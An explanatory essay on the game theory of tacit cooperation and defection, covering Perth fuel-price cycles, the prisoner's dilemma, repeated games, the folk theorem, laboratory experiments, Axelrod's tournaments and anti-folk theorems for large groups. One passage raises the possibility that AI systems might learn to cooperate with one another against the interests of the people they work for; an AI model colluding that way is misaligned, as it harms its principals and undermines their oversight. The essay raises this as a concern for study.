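# Defection, Tacit Cooperation and the Capacity of Institutions to Handle Advanced AI

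## What tacit cooperation and defection are

Tacit cooperation is cooperation that rests only on the parties' expectations of one another, without a binding agreement or an outside enforcer. Each party holds back from taking advantage of the others because it expects them to hold back too, and to retaliate if it doesn't. Defection is the action that benefits the individual more now and leaves the others worse off. The theory of both developed through the study of price competition between large firms and nuclear strategy, and it is now central to the debate over how AI companies, governments and AI systems will treat one another.

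Two petrol stations stand on facing corners. Each pays $1.50 a litre wholesale and charges $1.70, and drivers split evenly between them, so each sells 5,000 litres a day and earns $1,000. If one station cuts its price by a cent and drivers all go where petrol is cheapest, that station sells all 10,000 litres at a margin of 19 cents and earns $1,900, while its neighbour earns nothing. The neighbour will presumably respond. If it matches the cut, each earns $950, and each can again gain by undercutting the other. After a few weeks of such cuts, both are selling close to cost. The owners can foresee this without talking to each other, so both may keep their price at $1.70.

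Perth, in Western Australia, had a market like this on a larger scale. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) reconstructed its history from 1.6 million daily prices at 687 stations between 2001 and 2015. A state programme requires every retailer to file the next day's prices by 2 pm and hold them for 24 hours, and the government posts them online, so nobody can cut prices in secret. Between 2009 and 2012 the four big chains (BP, Caltex and the supermarkets Woolworths and Coles) settled into a routine in which prices jumped every Thursday and then fell by two cents a litre each day until the next jump. The average retail margin rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents after it. Part of that rise happened all over Australia, but Perth's margin grew by 1.00 to 3.49 cents relative to other cities, depending on the sample. The chains kept to the routine even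 though, on an estimate that Byrne and de Roos cite, a station that undercuts by one percent can expect to sell about 20 percent more that day.

The routine nearly collapsed early on. From April 2009 BP raised its prices on Wednesdays and its rivals followed on Thursdays. In August Caltex defected by waiting until Friday, and the others copied it, which left BP's stations 10 to 15 percent more expensive than everyone else's for two days of every week. After four months BP moved its own increases to Friday. With no company raising prices first, the cycle was unstable until February 2010. In March BP skipped its Wednesday increase for one week and raised prices at 38 stations on the Thursday instead. A week later Caltex, Woolworths and Coles were all raising prices on Thursday. Byrne and de Roos cannot rule out phone calls, but they take the rivals' gradual switch, at different speeds, as a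 sign that BP was communicating through its prices.

### One play: the prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the temptation to undercut is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on such puzzles in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, a research institute with an interest in nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept silent. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (A's first, then B's):

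| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in either case, so game theorists say that defection dominates. B is in the same position, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 3. A does not need to guess what B will do, or even to know B's payoffs. Trust would not help either, because A would still get more by defecting even if A were certain that B would cooperate.

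Mutual defection is also the only equilibrium of the single game. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. A player who abandons mutual defection alone drops from 1 to 0; a player who abandons mutual cooperation alone climbs from 3 to 5. (Taking turns at exploiting each other would not rescue the pair either, since 5 in one round and 0 in the next average 2.5, which is less than 3.)

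### Many plays: repetition, triggers and monitoring

Competing petrol stations face each other day after day, so they are in a repeated game, which is the same game played many times by players who can respond to what happened before. A strategy in a repeated game is a plan for the whole sequence. The most important one here is the trigger strategy, in which a player cooperates until it observes a defection, then punishes by defecting. The punishment never ends in the harshest form, but in a milder form known as tit for tat, it lasts only as long as the other side keeps defecting.

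Against the harshest trigger, a player who defects in the first round gets 5 and then 1 in every later round, while a player who cooperates gets 3 each round. Both have 6 after two rounds, and the defector is behind from the third round on. Whether that later loss deters a player depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts relative to this one, including the chance that it takes place. If the factor is 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 today. A player who is impatient, or who doubts that there will be a next round, defects to get the 5 now.

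Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both players know which round is the last. Neither can be punished later for defecting in that round, so both defect. Since they expect this whatever happens in the round before, they defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. This argument doesn't apply when the end is uncertain, because there is no known last round to reason back from. Even then, repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If B will always defect whatever A does, A's best reply is to always defect too, so permanent defection remains an equilibrium alongside the cooperative ones.

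A trigger also depends on monitoring, which is what players can observe of each other's actions. Theorists distinguish three kinds. Under perfect monitoring, everyone sees what everyone did, as in Perth. Under noisy but shared monitoring, everyone sees the same imperfect evidence. Villages on one lake, for example, all see the total catch fall but cannot tell whether somebody overfished or the season was poor. Under private monitoring, each player has its own imperfect evidence. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, uses the economist George Stigler's example of firms that each see only their own sales, which depend on every firm's price and on chance. A firm that has a bad week cannot tell whether a rival is secretly discounting or sales fell by chance, and the rival may not know that anyone has reason to suspect it. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private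 Monitoring*, attributes the mathematical difficulty of private monitoring to this lack of common information.

Cooperation can survive noisy information, at least between two people. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) had laboratory subjects play the same repeated prisoner's dilemma under each kind of monitoring, and the subjects sustained cooperation under all three. When information was noisy, they used more complicated and more lenient strategies, which limited the damage from false alarms.

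### More than two players: the public goods game

Most of the cases people worry about involve more than two parties, and the usual model for these is the public goods game. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, an experiment with 182 male volunteers from a German university, uses a typical version. Four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, regardless of how much each contributed.

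| Who contributes all 20 tokens | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | – |
| Three of the four | 24 | 44 |
| One of the four | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody | – | 20 |

Each token put in the pot produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it. A player who contributes all 20 therefore ends up 12 tokens worse off than if he had kept them, whatever the others do. He gets 32 rather than 44 if the other three contribute everything, and 8 rather than 20 if they contribute nothing. Defection is the dominant strategy, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but if all four players defect, each finishes with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would have had by all contributing.

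Punishment works differently in a larger group. In the prisoner's dilemma, A can punish B by defecting. Among four players, someone who stops contributing in protest hurts the defector and the two loyal contributors equally. The German experiment therefore added a second stage, in which players saw what each of the others had contributed and could spend their own tokens to punish them. But when one player pays to punish a defector, the others benefit from any later improvement in behaviour without paying. Leaving others to pay for punishment is called second-order free riding, and it has the same structure as the original problem.

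### Social dilemmas and coordination problems

The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game are both social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. *Conducting interactive experiments online* also uses the term "social dilemma" for a four-player public goods game played over ten periods.

In a pure coordination problem, by contrast, nobody gains by departing alone once all have settled on one option, so nobody needs watching or punishing. In an example of Wolitzky's, two players each choose G or B. They get 3 each if both choose G, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. A player who departs alone falls from 3 to 0 if both had settled on G, and from 1 to 0 if both had settled on B. The players may still choose differently or get stuck on B, but the remedy is information, such as an announcement or a published standard.

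Writers on AI use "coordination problem" for two kinds of problem. One is choosing a common format in which AI systems identify themselves to each other, where any format will do so long as everyone adopts it. The other is getting rival companies to hold back from a race, where each company may gain by pressing on while the others wait. A published standard may well settle the choice of format, but it would do very little to stop the race.

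The usage has some basis, because repetition mixes coordination problems with social dilemmas. A repeated prisoner's dilemma has cooperative equilibria and an equilibrium of permanent defection, and the players have to arrive at the same one. Wolitzky uses his coordination game as shorthand for the rest of a longer relationship. Perth shows both problems. Choosing a day was a coordination problem. Thursday was no better than Tuesday, but BP's pricing made it a focal point, an option that each party expects the others to pick. Sticking to Thursday was a social dilemma, because a chain could have drawn in its neighbour's customers with a lower price. To deal with that, the chains relied on being able to see and respond to each other's prices.

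### Tacit, explicit and enforced cooperation

If the owners of the two petrol stations met and promised to charge $1.70, they would have an explicit agreement. Talking makes it much easier to settle the price, the start date and what counts as a breach, but it doesn't change the payoffs. Undercutting still earns $1,900, and a secret cartel can hardly sue a member who cheats, so the agreement depends on fear of retaliation, just as the tacit one did.

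An enforced agreement changes the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting gains a player 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. If a court fines every defector 2.5, a player facing a cooperator gets 2.5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, while a player facing a defector gets −1.5 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Cooperation therefore dominates, even in a single play between strangers. If the court catches only half of all defections, the fine has to exceed 4 to make cooperation the better choice for players who maximize their expected payoff. Enforcement thus depends on monitoring, as trigger strategies do, though the court can monitor on everyone's behalf.

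The line between tacit and explicit cooperation is less clear than these definitions suggest. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes a later study of Melbourne, also by Byrne, in which large fuel retailers used a private price-sharing platform to work out coordinated prices. Market margins rose by about 30 percent over seven years. The article calls this both negotiation and tacit coordination. Economists and lawyers also draw the line in different places. As Byrne and de Roos explain, economists call an outcome collusive if it yields more profit than a single play of the game would and the threat of punishment sustains it, however the firms reached it. The law targets direct communication, but not firms that reach the same prices by watching each other.

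Cooperation can harm people outside the group, so the word should not be read as praise. The Perth retailers cooperated at the expense of drivers. Writing in Pursuit (2017), the University of Melbourne's magazine, Byrne put the cost at about 7 cents a litre, or roughly $120 a year for someone who fills a 70-litre tank twice a month, and noted that the practice was legal. That figure seems to count the whole rise in margins. The 2019 paper's comparison with other cities implies that the same driver lost between about $17 and $59 a year. Drivers had no part in the arrangement and no way to punish it. Pricing algorithms raise the same worry, as does any group of AI systems that might learn to cooperate against the interests of the people they work for.

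Two questions remain in dispute. The first is how patient the parties must be for tacit cooperation to last unaided, how well they must see each other, and how many of them there can be before defectors destroy it. The second is whether existing institutions can sustain cooperation where it would not last unaided and advanced AI is involved. An institution here is a standing set of rules with some means of monitoring, judging or sanctioning, such as a court, a regulator or a treaty body. The parties it would have to hold to cooperation include LLM agents (large language models that choose actions on their own) and the companies and states that build such systems. Some of these companies and states are now discussing pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development jointly with their rivals.

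## The case that repeated interaction is enough

Several theorists have argued that selfish parties can keep each other cooperating without a court or a police force if they expect to go on dealing with each other. In 1971 the economist James Friedman showed how the threat of losing future profits could hold competing firms to a profitable arrangement. The mathematician Robert Aumann did much to build the general theory of repeated games, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod applied the idea well beyond economics. In *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976), the political theorist Michael Taylor used it to argue against Thomas Hobbes, who had claimed that people need a sovereign to make them keep their agreements. Taylor argued that people who meet repeatedly can have good reason to cooperate without a state.

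Even a completely selfish player does better by cooperating if later rounds matter enough to that player. How much they must matter depends on the payoffs and on how the other player punishes defection.

### How much the future has to matter

In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the victim 0. Suppose B uses the harshest trigger strategy, known as the grim trigger, and so defects forever once A has defected. Write δ for the discount factor. If A always cooperates, its payoffs are worth

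3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If A defects straight away, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help A, because A faces the same comparison whenever it defects. The threshold isn't very high. If the discount factor reflects only the chance that the game will continue, a δ of 0.5 means that the relationship has an even chance of ending after each round and lasts two rounds on average.

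Tit for tat requires more patience than the grim trigger, because a partner who forgives can be exploited repeatedly. A can defect, cooperate once so that B cooperates again, and then defect again. A's payoffs run 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is at least as good when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3. Deterring permanent defection requires a δ of only 0.5, as with the grim trigger, so alternation sets the higher threshold.

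However, tit for tat's threat to retaliate isn't always credible. Suppose both players use tit for tat and A defects once. If B retaliates, the two take turns exploiting each other and B gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If B lets the defection pass, both go back to 3 a round. B does better by letting it pass whenever δ is above 2/3, which is also where the threat would start to deter defection. The grim trigger avoids this problem because once both players expect permanent defection, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

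In practice a round lasts only as long as the other side takes to react, so the discount factor is often far above these thresholds. The two petrol stations in the earlier example each earned $1,000 a day at the high price, and a station that undercut its neighbour earned $1,900. Suppose the neighbour's response starts a price war that wipes out both stations' profits for good. If an owner discounts future income at 5 percent a year and expects both stations to stay open, undercutting pays only if the neighbour takes more than 15 years to respond.

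### The folk theorem

These calculations illustrate a general result, which game theorists call the folk theorem because it was common knowledge among them in the 1950s before anyone had published it. In the theorem, a combination of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it, on average, through some pattern of play. Each player has a floor, the most it can secure for itself however hard the others try to hurt it. In the prisoner's dilemma the floor is 1, since a player who always defects never gets less. According to the theorem, any feasible combination that gives every player more than its floor is the outcome of some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, as long as the discount factor is close enough to 1.

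In Friedman's 1971 version, the threat is a permanent return to the single game's equilibrium, so the result covers outcomes that are better for everyone than that equilibrium. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended it to outcomes that give every player more than its floor, which in some games is lower than the equilibrium payoff. Because punishing a defector can also hurt the punishers, in their construction the punishment lasts a limited time and those who do their share get a reward afterwards. With three or more players, this requires a further condition that allows rewards to differ between players. In the prisoner's dilemma both versions cover the same outcomes, because mutual defection gives each player exactly its floor.

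The theorem allows a very wide range of equilibrium outcomes. Mutual cooperation is one. Another is for both players to cooperate in odd-numbered rounds and for A alone to defect in even-numbered ones, so that A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B accepts this if the discount factor is at least 0.85, because refusing would mean getting 1 in every round from then on. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. The economist Jean Tirole called this abundance "an embarrassment of riches", a description quoted in Dal Bó and Fréchette's (2016) survey of experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*.

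The folk theorem shows that selfish players *can* cooperate, but it gives no way to predict which equilibrium they will reach. Anyone who thinks repetition is enough needs a further argument for expecting the cooperative one.

### Betting on an unknown partner

One such argument starts from A's uncertainty about what B will do, which game theorists call strategic uncertainty. Suppose that each player will either use the grim trigger or always defect, that A doesn't know which B has chosen, and that the discount factor is 0.75. If B is using the grim trigger, A gets 12 over the whole game by using it too and 5 + 3 = 8 by always defecting, so cooperating gains A 4. If B always defects, A loses 1 by cooperating in the first round, and both defect after that. If p is the probability that B is using the grim trigger, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which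 means when p is above 0.2.

| Discount factor | A's total from cooperating with a cooperator | A's total from defecting on a cooperator | Probability of a cooperator at which A breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 0.06 |

Game theorists call cooperation risk-dominant when it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Here, cooperation is risk-dominant from 0.6 upwards. Between 0.5 and 0.6, it is an equilibrium, but a player who puts even odds on the partner cooperating should defect. At 0.9, a player should cooperate even with someone who will probably defect, because trying to cooperate loses 1 if it fails and gains an extra 16 if it succeeds.

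This is a better argument than the folk theorem for expecting cooperation, because it requires little trust when the future is long. But it depends on how much a cooperator loses by meeting a defector. If the victim's payoff were −10 instead of 0, the threshold for equilibrium would still be 0.5, because the grim-trigger calculation doesn't include that payoff. But at a discount factor of 0.75, A would have to be 73 percent sure that B would cooperate, up from 20 percent.

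### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters create a game with no known end by having a computer decide at random after each round whether to continue. The probability of continuation serves as the discount factor. The early results were weak. As Dal Bó and Fréchette recount, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan found in 1978 that raising this probability from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation only from 19 to 36 percent. Their subjects played one game per treatment, against a programmed opponent, so they had little chance to learn.

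Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had subjects play several games against each other. Cooperation was about four times as common when each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another as it was in single-round games. It was also more common than in games of the same expected length with a known last round, as the theory predicts.

The clearest test of strategic uncertainty is Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). In the experiment, 266 New York University undergraduates each played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new randomly chosen partner for every game. In each round, a player who defected while their partner cooperated got 50 points, and the partner got 12. If both defected, each got 25. If both cooperated, each got 32, 40 or 48, depending on the treatment. The probability that a game continued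 after each round was either 0.5 or 0.75, which made six treatments.

| Reward for mutual cooperation | Continuation probability | Break-even probability that the partner cooperates | Cooperation in first rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | none: cooperation is never the better bet | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 61% |
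| 48 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 85% |

Apart from one small reversal, cooperation rises as the confidence it requires falls. Experience widened the gaps between treatments. In the treatment where cooperation was not an equilibrium, first-round cooperation fell from 29 percent in the earliest games to under 6 percent in games that began after 110 rounds of play. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, it fell from 31 to 22 percent over the same period. Where it was risk-dominant, it rose from 47 to 71 percent, but even there, three of the nine sessions ended with less cooperation than they started with. These results count against the assumption that patient players will find the cooperative equilibrium simply because it exists.

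The survey pools data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices, and finds the same pattern. By the seventh game, 49 percent of subjects opened with cooperation where it was an equilibrium and 14 percent where it wasn't, but the treatments in which it was an equilibrium varied widely. In one, a cooperator who met a defector lost eight times as much as mutual cooperation was worth, and hardly anyone cooperated. For the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used above, the survey's regression for the fifteenth game implies that 10 percent would cooperate in a single round, 43 percent at a continuation probability of 0.5, 64 percent at 0.75 and 75 percent at 0.9. The figures are rough because the regression smooths over the thresholds, but they suggest that at 0.9 a quarter of experienced players would open with defection, even though a 6 percent chance of meeting a cooperator would justify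 cooperating.

Self-interest seems to explain most of the cooperation that occurs. Dal Bó and Fréchette find no robust evidence that altruism, patience, gender or training in economics affects how much people cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium. In one experiment they describe, subjects could make their choice depend on whether the round was the last one, and they defected more often if it was. Three simple strategies account for most play: always defecting, the grim trigger and tit for tat. Luck also matters, since a subject whose previous partner had opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation in the next game, usually with a different partner. Two groups with identical payoffs could therefore end up cooperating at different rates because of who met whom early on.

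Mistakes are a further difficulty, because a single one can lock two tit-for-tat players into alternating retaliation. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested cooperation under such mistakes with 384 subjects. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, and the computer reversed each player's chosen move with probability 1/8. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. A player who cooperated gave up 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. With a benefit of 3, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and subjects cooperated 32 percent of the time. With benefits of 4, 5 and 8, they cooperated 49, 61 and 59 percent of the time, respectively.

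The subjects responded to errors by becoming more patient with each other. With a benefit of 8 and no errors, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection in 42 percent of cases. The figure was 77 percent with an error rate of 1/16 and 66 percent with a rate of 1/8. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections in a row before punishing. Even so, overall cooperation was 82 percent at the lower error rate but only 59 percent at the higher one. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016, and FORRT's online atlas of replications records the attempt as successful in its entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

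### Axelrod's tournaments and the trenches

Axelrod wanted to know which strategy earns the most against varied opponents. As *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) recounts, he collected 14 entries in 1980 and matched them against each other in games of 200 rounds. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. A second tournament drew 62 entries from game theorists and readers of small-computer magazines. This time, each game had a 0.99654 probability of continuing after every round. Axelrod drew five game lengths this way and used them for every pair, and the games averaged 151 rounds. Tit for tat won again, even though the entrants knew the strategies from the first tournament.

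Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four qualities: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as the other side cooperates, and it is easy to understand. It can't outscore any individual opponent, since it only defects after the opponent has. It won the tournaments by doing well with nearly everyone, while the more aggressive entries lowered each other's scores.

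The tournaments are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. The chance of another round was far above any of the thresholds derived earlier, and the ranking depended on who entered. *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out that many entries in the second tournament would have beaten tit for tat in the first. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that a tournament also doesn't show how ordinary people play. The second tournament can now at least be inspected, because *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) got the original Fortran code for 63 strategies running again.

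Axelrod's best-known real example is the informal truces on the Western Front in the First World War, which the sociologist Tony Ashworth had documented. Where the same units faced each other for weeks, soldiers often aimed to miss, and the artillery shelled predictable places at predictable hours. Snipers sometimes fired at one spot on a wall until they made a hole in it, to show what they could do if provoked. An unexpected attack brought retaliation, and troops leaving the line explained the local understanding to their replacements. The generals opposed the truces, so no authority was enforcing them. High command eventually undermined them by ordering raids, which the men couldn't fake because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties.

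The statistician Andrew Gelman has objected that this may not have been a prisoner's dilemma. A soldier who opened fire drew attention to himself and gained very little, so holding fire may have been the safer choice even for a single day. That seems right for many of the men, and it makes the truces weaker evidence that repetition can overcome a real temptation to defect. But the retaliation and the briefings suggest that the soldiers believed the other side's restraint depended on their own.

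### The evolutionary objection

Axelrod also argued that tit for tat would spread through a population in which successful strategies multiply, by reproduction or imitation, and would then resist invasion by other strategies. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum challenged this in 1987 by proving that no pure strategy (one without randomizing) is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when the future matters enough. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, selection drives out any rare alternative.

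Their argument against tit for tat uses two kinds of newcomer. Some play suspicious tit for tat, defecting in the first round and copying their partner's previous move after that. Others play tit for two tats, retaliating only after two defections in a row. When an ordinary tit-for-tat player meets a suspicious one, they take turns retaliating, and the ordinary player gets 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on. A tit-for-two-tats player ignores the opening defection and gets 0, 3, 3, 3 and so on. If the discount factor is above 2/3, tit for two tats does better than tit for tat against suspicious players and equally well against everyone else, so it can spread.

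Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen later showed that every equilibrium of the repeated dilemma is vulnerable to a similar two-step invasion when the discount factor is high enough. In a population of tit-for-tat players with a discount factor of 0.9, unconditional cooperators can drift in because everyone cooperates and earns 30 per game. But a defector gets 50 from an unconditional cooperator and 14 from a tit-for-tat player. Once more than 44 percent of the population cooperates unconditionally, a defector averages more than 30 and defection spreads.

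Populations can escape from defection in the same way. Among permanent defectors, suspicious tit-for-tat players earn the same as everyone else, so they can drift in. Once they make up just over a tenth of the population, a newcomer playing tit for two tats earns more than the defectors, because it gets 27 from each suspicious player it meets, while the defectors get 10 from each other. The population moves back towards cooperation, and the cycle can start again.

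The objection refutes the idea that evolution settles on tit for tat, or that a cooperative convention is safe forever once it has taken hold. It does not refute the equilibrium argument, because the first newcomers in each of these invasions gain nothing by being different, and a player who chooses deliberately therefore has no reason to become one. Firms and states may still drift, for instance by letting their ability to retaliate decay after years without using it. The objection also does not show that defection wins in the long run. The populations in García and van Veelen's simulations were reasonably cooperative on average.

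When players occasionally defect by accident, punishers have to punish, so they no longer behave the same way as unconditional cooperators. Fudenberg and colleagues explain that some evolutionary models then predict cooperation. In a model by Boyd, these mistakes allow cooperative strategies to be stable, but uncooperative strategies are stable too.

### When nobody knows the exact discount factor

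The calculations so far assume that both players know how patient they both are. Firms and governments rarely know this about each other, and they may not know it about themselves. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014) analyses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player is unsure of the other's patience. Cooperation then depends on each player's beliefs about the other's discount factor and about the other's beliefs. A patient player may defect because it fears the other thinks it is impatient.

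In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) look for equilibria that don't depend on the exact discount factor. They require each player's strategy to be optimal at every discount factor above some level. This suits players that are groups, such as countries, parties or companies, whose members may differ in patience but can all accept the same strategy.

If the players can see each other's moves, the requirement rules out very little. A version of the folk theorem still holds, and in the prisoner's dilemma the grim trigger meets the requirement because it works at every discount factor from 0.5 up. If the players share the same noisy evidence, they can still sustain some cooperation, but not with the more elaborate schemes in which they occasionally defect at random to improve detection. A player will randomize only if its options are equally good,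 which requires rewards that match the discount factor exactly.

Private evidence damages cooperation much more. Suppose each player gets its own noisy signal, and A's signal contains no information about what B has seen. If A expects B to cooperate, A will put a bad signal down to chance. A would then lose by punishing B, unless A happens to be indifferent between punishing and continuing to cooperate. The usual theory of cooperation under private monitoring relies on that indifference, which again requires precise knowledge of the discount factor. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, permanent defection is the only equilibrium left in the prisoner's dilemma.

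Cooperation between human players doesn't seem so fragile. In the experiment by Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette described earlier, pairs of subjects sustained cooperation under private monitoring too. But they knew the probability that the game would continue, and each had only one partner to watch.

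## The case that defectors undo cooperation in large or poorly observed groups

Most of the experiments described so far paired two people, so a player who suffered a defection knew whom to blame. But in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a member of a large group who pays towards a common benefit gets back only a small share of what the payment produces, and that nobody notices if that member stops paying. Olson concluded that the members will not act in their common interest, even if all of them would gain, unless somebody coerces them or rewards those who take part. In 1971 the political theorist Russell Hardin showed that this problem has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of clean air. Every driver may be better off if all of them pay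 a bit extra for cleaner cars, but one driver's exhaust makes no noticeable difference, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

The idea is much older than Olson. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, quote David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that his own failure would mean "the abandoning of the whole project". Hume thought that a thousand people could never do this because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. But the threat of abandonment makes the two neighbours cooperate, and it isn't obvious why it wouldn't also work on a thousand people.

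### Large groups without mistakes

If everyone can see everyone else's actions and nobody makes mistakes, the threat does work on a thousand people. Take the public goods game from earlier, in which the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, and let N players use the grim trigger, so that all of them stop contributing for good once anyone fails to contribute. Measured in units of one player's endowment, each gets 1.6 per round while all contribute and 1 per round once nobody does. A lone defector keeps 1 and also receives a share of the others' contributions, which comes to 1.6(N − 1)/N. The comparison that gave the two-player thresholds now gives

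δ ≥ (N − 1.6)/(1.6(N − 1)).

This is 0.5 for 4 players and 0.62 for 100, and it never exceeds 0.625, however large the group. The temptation to defect grows little with group size because players in a group of four already give up most of each token they contribute. A player in a group of 100 also has about as much to lose by defecting as a player in a group of four, since a single defection ends everyone's cooperation.

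However, cooperation may be harder to *start* in a large group. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, tested this with groups of two, three, four, six and nine. They chose the payoffs so that the minimum discount factor was the same at every group size. In one version, each player earned 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. Subjects could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and could see what proportion of the group was cooperating but not who was defecting. Each game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average.

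On average, pairs cooperated 57 percent of the time and groups of nine 13 percent. In groups of four or more, almost all cooperation ended within the first minute. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more with practice, and their rates were 29 and 45 percentage points higher, respectively, in the last seven games than in the first seven. Larger groups didn't learn to cooperate.

The likely explanation is strategic uncertainty. Suppose each of the others opens with the grim trigger with probability 0.9. In a pair, a player then has a 90 percent chance of lasting cooperation, but in a group of nine the chance is only 43 percent, because all eight of the others must open that way. This explains only why cooperation falls with group size. On Martínez-Martínez and Normann's own measure, cooperation was risk-dominant even for nine players, so a subject who gave each of the others an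 even chance of opening with the grim trigger should have used it too. Most members of large groups seem to have been less optimistic than that, or to have given up sooner.

### What a one percent error rate does

The grim trigger becomes much weaker in a large group if players make mistakes. Suppose a player who means to contribute fails to do so one time in a hundred, and the others can't tell an accident from a defection. In a group of N players, cooperation survives a round only if nobody slips, which has probability 0.99^N. The next round of cooperation is therefore worth δ × 0.99^N instead of δ, so the new threshold for δ is the old one divided by 0.99^N.

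| Players | Required discount factor without mistakes | Chance that a round passes without a mistake | Required discount factor with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.37 | none is high enough |

Four players can expect about 25 rounds before an accident ends their cooperation, while 100 players can expect fewer than two. With 49 or more players, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. A player in a group of 100 who considers defecting knows there is a 63 percent chance each round that the other 99 will set off the collapse anyway. In a group of 1,000, that chance is more than 99.99 percent, so the player's own choice makes almost no difference to whether cooperation collapses.

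A group of 100 can sustain cooperation by being more forgiving, as the subjects in the noisy two-player experiments were, at least if its members are very patient. Suppose the players ignore up to two missing contributions in a round and stop contributing permanently only if three or more are missing. False alarms then occur in 8 percent of rounds instead of 63 percent, and the group can sustain cooperation at discount factors of 0.97 or higher.

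Ignoring small numbers of failures isn't enough to sustain cooperation in a much larger group, because A's defection then matters only if the others' mistakes bring the total exactly to the limit. With 1,000 players, there are about ten accidents in a typical round. A limit close to ten causes constant false alarms, but if the limit is far above ten, A's defection almost never makes the difference. The best limit is 26 missing contributions, and even then the discount factor must be about 0.9999997. If rounds were daily and δ reflected only the chance of another round, the group would have to expect to last for more than 9,000 years.

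### The anti-folk theorems

These calculations are for a particular game and punishment, but Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved a general limit on how much one player will sacrifice for future payoffs. Suppose that each player's payoff in a round lies between 0 and 1, and that the discount factor is 0.9. A player can then lose at most 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 across all later rounds. Suppose also that the player's action can change the probability of any public evidence by at most one percentage point. Defecting then lowers the player's expected future payoffs by at most 0.09, so no player will give up more than 0.09 in any round to cooperate.

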